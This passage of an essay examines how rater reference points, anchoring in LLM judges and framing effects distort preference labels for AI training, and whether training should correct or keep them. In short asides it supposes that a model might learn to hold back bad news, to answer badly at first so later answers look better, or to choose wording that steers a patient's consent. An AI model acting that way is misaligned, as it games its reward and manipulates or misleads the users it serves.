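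Correction is still possible, because some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as setting the position term to zero. Developers can also include pairs with a known answer, such as two copies of a response with a factual error added to one. If raters miss the error more often after a certain kind of response, that is clearly a mistake. Applying the result to questions of tone or tact also requires assuming that raters make the same mistakes there. Shah and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that people plan in the same way in similar situations, and call it strong.

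An approximate model of the bias can be enough. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different biases and tested how well an algorithm inferred what they wanted. When the algorithm assumed that a biased person made random errors, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. In many cases, it did much better when given the right kind of bias, even without its strength. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assumes random errors, so even a rough correction for the effect of the previous response could help. The correction would have to be in the right direction, though, since correcting for contrast when raters assimilate would increase the error.

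Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make people's preferences easier to infer if the algorithm knows about it. One of their simulated drivers plans only a short way ahead and starts to overtake if she cares about speed. A driver who plans further ahead stays in lane whatever she wants, so her behaviour reveals less. Loss aversion was the only bias that gave no such advantage at any strength they tried.

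All of this evidence comes from simulations, because only there do researchers know what the "people" wanted.

### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

An AI judge can read each pair of responses in a fresh session, with no earlier responses to compare them with. It doesn't get tired over a batch, and showing it each pair in both orders takes little effort. A developer can therefore completely remove some causes of a shifting reference point, which is impossible with people. But earlier scores can affect the judge's verdict if its prompt includes them.

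In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the text and the scoring rules. In the others, the researchers added that the text was a revision and gave a previous score, which they had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. The extra information lowered the average score of seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for the largest Llama model. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

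This looks like anchoring, but it may not be a simple pull towards a number. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, a previous score of 1 lowered the result about as much as a score of 3.9. The model may have treated any failing score as evidence that the text had problems, which would be reasonable if the score were real. The prompts also gave the number of the attempt, and no previous score was high, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of an earlier rejection. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

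A second experiment used 441 business messages that people had sorted into three categories. GPT-4.1 rechecked messages that an older system had misclassified, and it corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the wrong label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. The researchers also attached wrong labels to messages that the older system had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them, about 10%.

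Telling the judge to ignore the earlier verdict gave mixed results. In the sorting task, accuracy with a warning was the same whether or not the wrong label was present. In a scoring task, previous scores lowered the result by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning and 0.63 when the model had to reason step by step. Kapetanovic and colleagues say the direct safeguard is to leave out the irrelevant information. The same advice makes sense for human rating forms, where a displayed score can also shift the answer.

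The judge in Horter and colleagues' method may also go along with a rater's label if it sees the label before assessing it. In their larger experiment, they asked the judge which of two responses was more biased, showing the responses in both orders. A developer can ask that question without revealing the rater's choice and bring in the label afterwards.

AI models can also help human raters instead of replacing them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes showing raters AI-written critiques that point out mistakes, and cites a study in which people with critiques found more bugs than people without them. A critique could point out that the carpet answer lacks a warning about hot water, an omission the rater might otherwise notice only beside an answer that includes the warning. The rater's judgment would then depend less on which other response is shown.

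However, raters may struggle to tell whether a critique is correct, and a confident critique could itself anchor their judgment. A developer could ask for a verdict both before and after showing the critique, and keep both labels. On pairs with a known error, comparing the two verdicts would show whether critiques help raters find mistakes or only persuade them to agree.

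## Should training correct these effects or preserve them?

Training should correct for a reference point that only the rater has, because the people who later use the model don't share it. The right choice is less clear when users themselves would feel a loss. Training should correct for that feeling if it distorts their judgment of an answer, but preserve its effect if the feeling is a real harm caused by the answer.

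### Correcting what the rater would disown

If a rater learned that she had approved a mediocre answer only because the previous one was terrible, she would probably want to change her label. Horter and colleagues rely on this idea in their method for weighting suspicious labels. They assume that people have true preferences that a bias can hide, and they try to learn what a person would have said without it. They also point out that mental shortcuts help people decide quickly, while a language model isn't under the same time pressure and has less reason to inherit them.

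The economist Ryan Oprea has offered evidence that the patterns prospect theory describes are mistakes. He gave people tasks that resembled gambles but had fixed payoffs, so choosing a lower payoff was plainly an error. Their errors followed much the same patterns as their choices between real gambles. According to *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), he concluded that theories built to explain these patterns are a poor guide to people's welfare. But when Bernheim and colleagues ran similar tasks, most of the resemblance disappeared among people who understood that the fixed payoffs involved no risk. Their experiments covered aversion to small risks and the certainty effect, so they don't settle whether loss aversion is a mistake.

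A developer who wants to correct labels also needs a way to tell which influences on their judgments people would disown. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this.

### Counting a felt loss as a real cost

If losing a familiar tool upsets someone more than gaining an equally useful one pleases them, a model that treats the loss and the gain as equal will sometimes leave that person worse off. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the feeling of loss is part of what an outcome is worth to a person, so it is rational to avoid losses in order to avoid that feeling.

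Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, examine this choice for policy, using German workers' decisions about when to retire. They show that whether reference dependence is a bias determines which effects of a policy count towards welfare. In an earlier version of the paper, they conclude that lowering people's reference points generally makes them better off, unless other biases or effects on third parties outweigh the benefit. Their assessment of price changes depends strongly on whether one calls reference dependence a bias.

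A chatbot can lower a user's reference point by warning that a first draft will be rough. The user is then less disappointed by the same draft. But if training penalizes the disappointment users feel, a model could learn to promise little or to hold back bad news.

The argument that losses deserve extra weight because they hurt more also supports only as much extra weight as the difference people feel. People show less loss aversion when they report feelings than when they choose, so a developer couldn't use this argument to justify a λ of 2.25 estimated from choices between gambles.

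### When there may be no preference to recover

Correcting these effects assumes that people have stable preferences beneath the bias. In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this assumption treats a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell. They argued that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. A man in a cafeteria who takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first may have made no error of reasoning. Even with unlimited attention and intelligence, he couldn't work out which he really wants, because his desire depends on what he sees first.

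One reply is that a corrected preference can be useful even if it isn't stored anywhere in the mind. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats a corrected preference as an account of what matters most to a person, which that person can accept or dispute. On this view, the person judges whether a correction is right, and some people may have no settled answer.

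Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton raised a broader objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argued that preferences leave out the values and reasons behind a choice, and that people may be unable to rank some values against each other. They proposed that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role that the people it affects could agree on. For example, a model that explains medical treatments could follow a standard of presenting risks fairly, without first working out what each patient prefers.

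In *Lecture 8*, Lambert doubts that a single score can represent preferences. A classic theorem shows that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if maximising such a score. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences change over time, depend on framing and combine many qualities.

If people construct preferences while answering, a model can help to form them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore want developers to govern how AI systems change what people want over time, and to favour changes that people endorse on reflection. They cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. If a chatbot gets a hesitant user to pick a plan, the user may later like the plan partly because they picked it.

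Some influences on a label are still more acceptable than others. Ghafouri and colleagues think that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. But they don't want models to learn variation that depends on the wording or the order of presentation. They recommend discarding or discounting answers from people with no opinion, and fixing the form of the question when it caused the answer.

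### Predicting with the bias and advising without it

A developer can also treat these effects differently for different purposes. A model that forecasts how customers will react to a price rise needs to include their loss aversion, if they have any, or its forecasts will be wrong, but a model that advises one of those customers on a pension can leave it out. This separation is useful because the same data can serve both purposes.

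A model that can predict how people respond to wording can use those predictions to steer the person it is advising. If it predicts that a patient will accept surgery when told "nine in ten survive," it can get consent by choosing those words. Preserving these effects for some uses and correcting them for others therefore works only if developers restrict how a model uses its predictions when it gives advice.

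Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained models to reproduce different attitudes to risk. They started with 400 personas (short descriptions of invented people) written by a language model. The two models in the study, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), labelled each persona as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The researchers then paired a statement that fitted the label with one that didn't. For a risk-loving persona, for example, the preferred statement might call risky bets thrilling. They trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

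To test the result, they had the models choose between gambles and sure sums on behalf of new personas, and estimated λ from the answers:

| Persona | Llama before | Llama after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk for gains and losses | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Seeks risk for gains, avoids it for losses | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Avoids risk for gains, seeks it for losses | 0.31 | 0.13 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
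| Avoids risk for gains and losses | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

Every λ moved in the intended direction, though OLMo's moved only slightly, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. But even Llama's most cautious personas still had a λ below 1, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains, whereas both meta-analytic averages for people are above 1.

The training used no human choices, so the models learned a language model's assumptions about how different people treat risk. Llama labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse and 24.5% of the men. Liu and colleagues note that earlier research also found women more risk-averse on average, but a gap this large looks more like a stereotype. A model that uses such labels will make errors when it predicts a market, and if it gives advice, it could steer a woman towards bonds because of her sex.

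### Keeping the rankings that survive every frame

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options without guessing at a person's hidden preferences. It compares the person's choices under different frames, meaning conditions such as wording or order that don't change the options. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice between them depends on the frame, neither ranks above the other.

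The test can't require that a response never lose, because raters are inconsistent and even good responses sometimes lose by chance. A workable version would require a response to win more than half the time in every frame. In the earlier calculations, when two responses were compared on a single quality scale, the better one won more than half the time whatever the reference point, so the test still ranks it higher. The preference between the accurate response A and the warm response B reversed depending on the previous response, so the test doesn't rank that pair.

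A developer could leave such pairs out of training. The evidence doesn't support labelling them as ties, because a tie means that the responses are equally good, while the test shows only that these choices can't rank them. The drawback of omitting them is that developers still need human judgment for many of these pairs, such as those that set accuracy against warmth.

The test also ranks fewer pairs as the number of frames grows. A single frame in which raters misread the question could eliminate a ranking that holds in every other frame. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the analyst to exclude choices based on a misunderstanding, but the analyst then faces the problem of identifying mistakes again.

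Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of identifying mistaken choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Checking whether people understood the facts of a choice was fairly reliable but missed many errors. The other two methods disagreed about aversion to small risks. Comparison with riskless tasks implied that it was a mistake, while people's confidence in their choices implied that lacking it was a mistake. Low confidence often meant only that people weren't sure a gamble would turn out well, or that they liked both options about equally. A rater could likewise have low confidence in a correct label because the two responses were close.

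### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Reconsideration experiments let people decide whether to correct their own choices. Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The students saw the same decisions in different forms, such as a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, or a single 25% chance. When a student's choices conflicted, the researchers then showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could change either choice, both or neither.

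Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students resolved 46.0% of the conflicts they were shown but made a change only 1.9% of the time when shown two choices that already agreed, so the invitation to revise doesn't explain the result by itself.

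One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had already turned down a safe investment, and the rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. This is weak support for preserving loss aversion. The steady rate looks like a sign of a reference point that people stand by, but the researchers' model of such a reference point predicted that turning down the safe option would make people bolder, and about as many became more cautious as became bolder.

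The students' explanations also fit more than one view of preferences. When they revised a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as progress towards a considered preference, but the second could equally mean that the experiment helped to create the preference. Stability across sessions rose much less than consistency within them. Among students who saw the same sums in both sessions, initial choices matched across sessions 72.5% of the time and final choices 77.7%.

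Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first tested which of six rules of rational choice people wanted to follow. They showed 110 people, mostly students, each rule as a simple picture and offered to let it make a later choice for them. About 85% accepted a typical rule, while only about 10% accepted its opposite. The participants then chose between real gambles and often broke rules they had accepted. When they did, they could change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone.

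| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| No circular choices | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| The same question should get the same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Choose the gamble with better chances of a high prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Mixing both gambles with a third shouldn't reverse the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
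| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Some people may comply just because a screen shows them a rule, so the 47% doesn't mean that people regard half of all violations as mistakes. In an online study of 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested both the rule about mixing gambles and its opposite. In 31% of violations of either rule, people changed their choices to follow it.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data rule by rule. People revised more readily for the real rule than for its opposite in only two cases, unchosen options and circular choices. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for unchosen options, but the effects were smaller. The data provide little evidence about repeated questions because they include only seven violations of the opposite rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) objects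 more generally that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching".

The best-supported result concerns unchosen options, so it is relevant to the attraction effect. If raters are like these participants, many would disown that effect. There is much weaker evidence that raters would disown loss aversion, and all the experiments used money rather than text.

### How the positions apply

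The four positions recommend different treatments, but they overlap:

| Position | Rater who has just read a poor response | User who loses a familiar feature | Patient who reads survival or mortality figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the effect | Remove it | Give the loss no extra weight | Find the choice that the patient would make knowing both |
| Count felt losses | Remove it, since users don't feel it | Count the loss while it lasts | Count fears that persist under both wordings |
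| No underlying preference | Improve the task without claiming to find a true rating | Let the user choose and undo | Help the patient form a view |
| Divide by use | Include it when predicting labels, but not in the reward | Predict the complaint, advise on lasting usefulness | Predict the effect of wording, but show both |

### The rater after a poor response

A rater may feel relief when a better response follows a poor one, but the eventual user never saw the poor response and doesn't benefit from that relief. Even someone who thinks felt losses and gains matter therefore has no reason to build the rater's relief into the reward. This makes it easy to defend randomizing task order and correcting ratings for the effect of the previous response.

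The positions lead to different conclusions when earlier responses have taught the rater something. After twenty answers, a rater may have a better idea of what a chatbot can do and may reasonably expect more. A developer who removes every effect of experience would also remove the effect of that knowledge. Any correction needs a standard, and users' expectations are a more relevant one than the last response the rater read.

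A thumbs-up in a chat is different because the rater is the user. Someone who has just received a useless answer may be grateful for a mediocre one. Counting that gratitude in full would reward the model partly for its own earlier failure. If training rewards whole conversations, a model could learn to start badly so that its later answers seem better. A developer can care about the user's experience and still judge the second answer as if the first had been decent.

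### The user whose familiar feature disappears

Suppose a user asks a model to tidy up a small app, and the edit removes a shortcut worth 2 units a week to the user and adds a search box worth 3. Without extra weight on losses, the edit is worth 1 unit a week. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, with a λ of 2.25, also counts the user's feelings of gain (3) and loss (2.25 × 2 = 4.5), so the edit is worth 1 + 3 − 4.5 = −0.5 in the first week.

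If the user gets used to the new version after a week, both feelings fade and each later week is worth 1. By the end of the second week the edit has done more good than harm, and it is an improvement under both ways of counting. The two ways give different results if the user needs the app only for a presentation tomorrow, or never gets used to the new version.

A paid rater who compares the two versions has never used the shortcut. The rater's reference point is probably the last edit on the screen, so the label can include a loss that the user doesn't feel and omit one that the user does. Training can correct for the rater's loss and still respect the user's, but ordinary preference labels don't contain the information needed to respect the user's. To get that information, a developer could collect judgments from people who use the app, or tell raters which features the user relies on.

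The model can often avoid the question by asking before it removes anything and making the change easy to undo. If people judge losses against what they expect, a warning also helps, because a user who expects the shortcut to be removed will feel the loss less. All four positions can accept this approach, though asking about every small change would have drawbacks too.

### The patient choosing a treatment

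In the lung cancer experiment, 18% of people chose radiation under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording. Different people read each version, but if the groups were alike, at least 26% would switch from surgery to radiation when the wording changed from survival to mortality. If nobody would switch the other way, 56% prefer surgery under both wordings and 18% prefer radiation under both. Bernheim and Rangel's test would then give a ranking for 74% of people and none for the other 26%.

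The feeling of loss is a poor reason to preserve this effect, because the treatments have the same consequences however they are described. The fear of dying in the operation may still deserve weight, because only surgery carries that immediate risk, even though more surgery patients are alive after five years. A patient who most wants to live until a daughter's wedding next month has a good reason to choose radiation, and that reason doesn't depend on the wording.

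Training can pass raters' framing preferences on to patients. If raters prefer explanations that sound reassuring, a model may learn to give survival figures alone, and patients who read its explanations will choose surgery more often. Raters who were judging the prose would then have influenced medical decisions without knowing it.

The natural remedy is to show the patient both sets of figures, and the model can check that the patient has understood them. Some patients may still change their minds from one day to the next. Someone who believes in an underlying preference will keep asking questions to find it, while Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would see no reason to assume that one exists. Both sides can ask the patient how much the next month matters compared with the next five years. They disagree about whether the patient already had a preference or formed it partly by answering.
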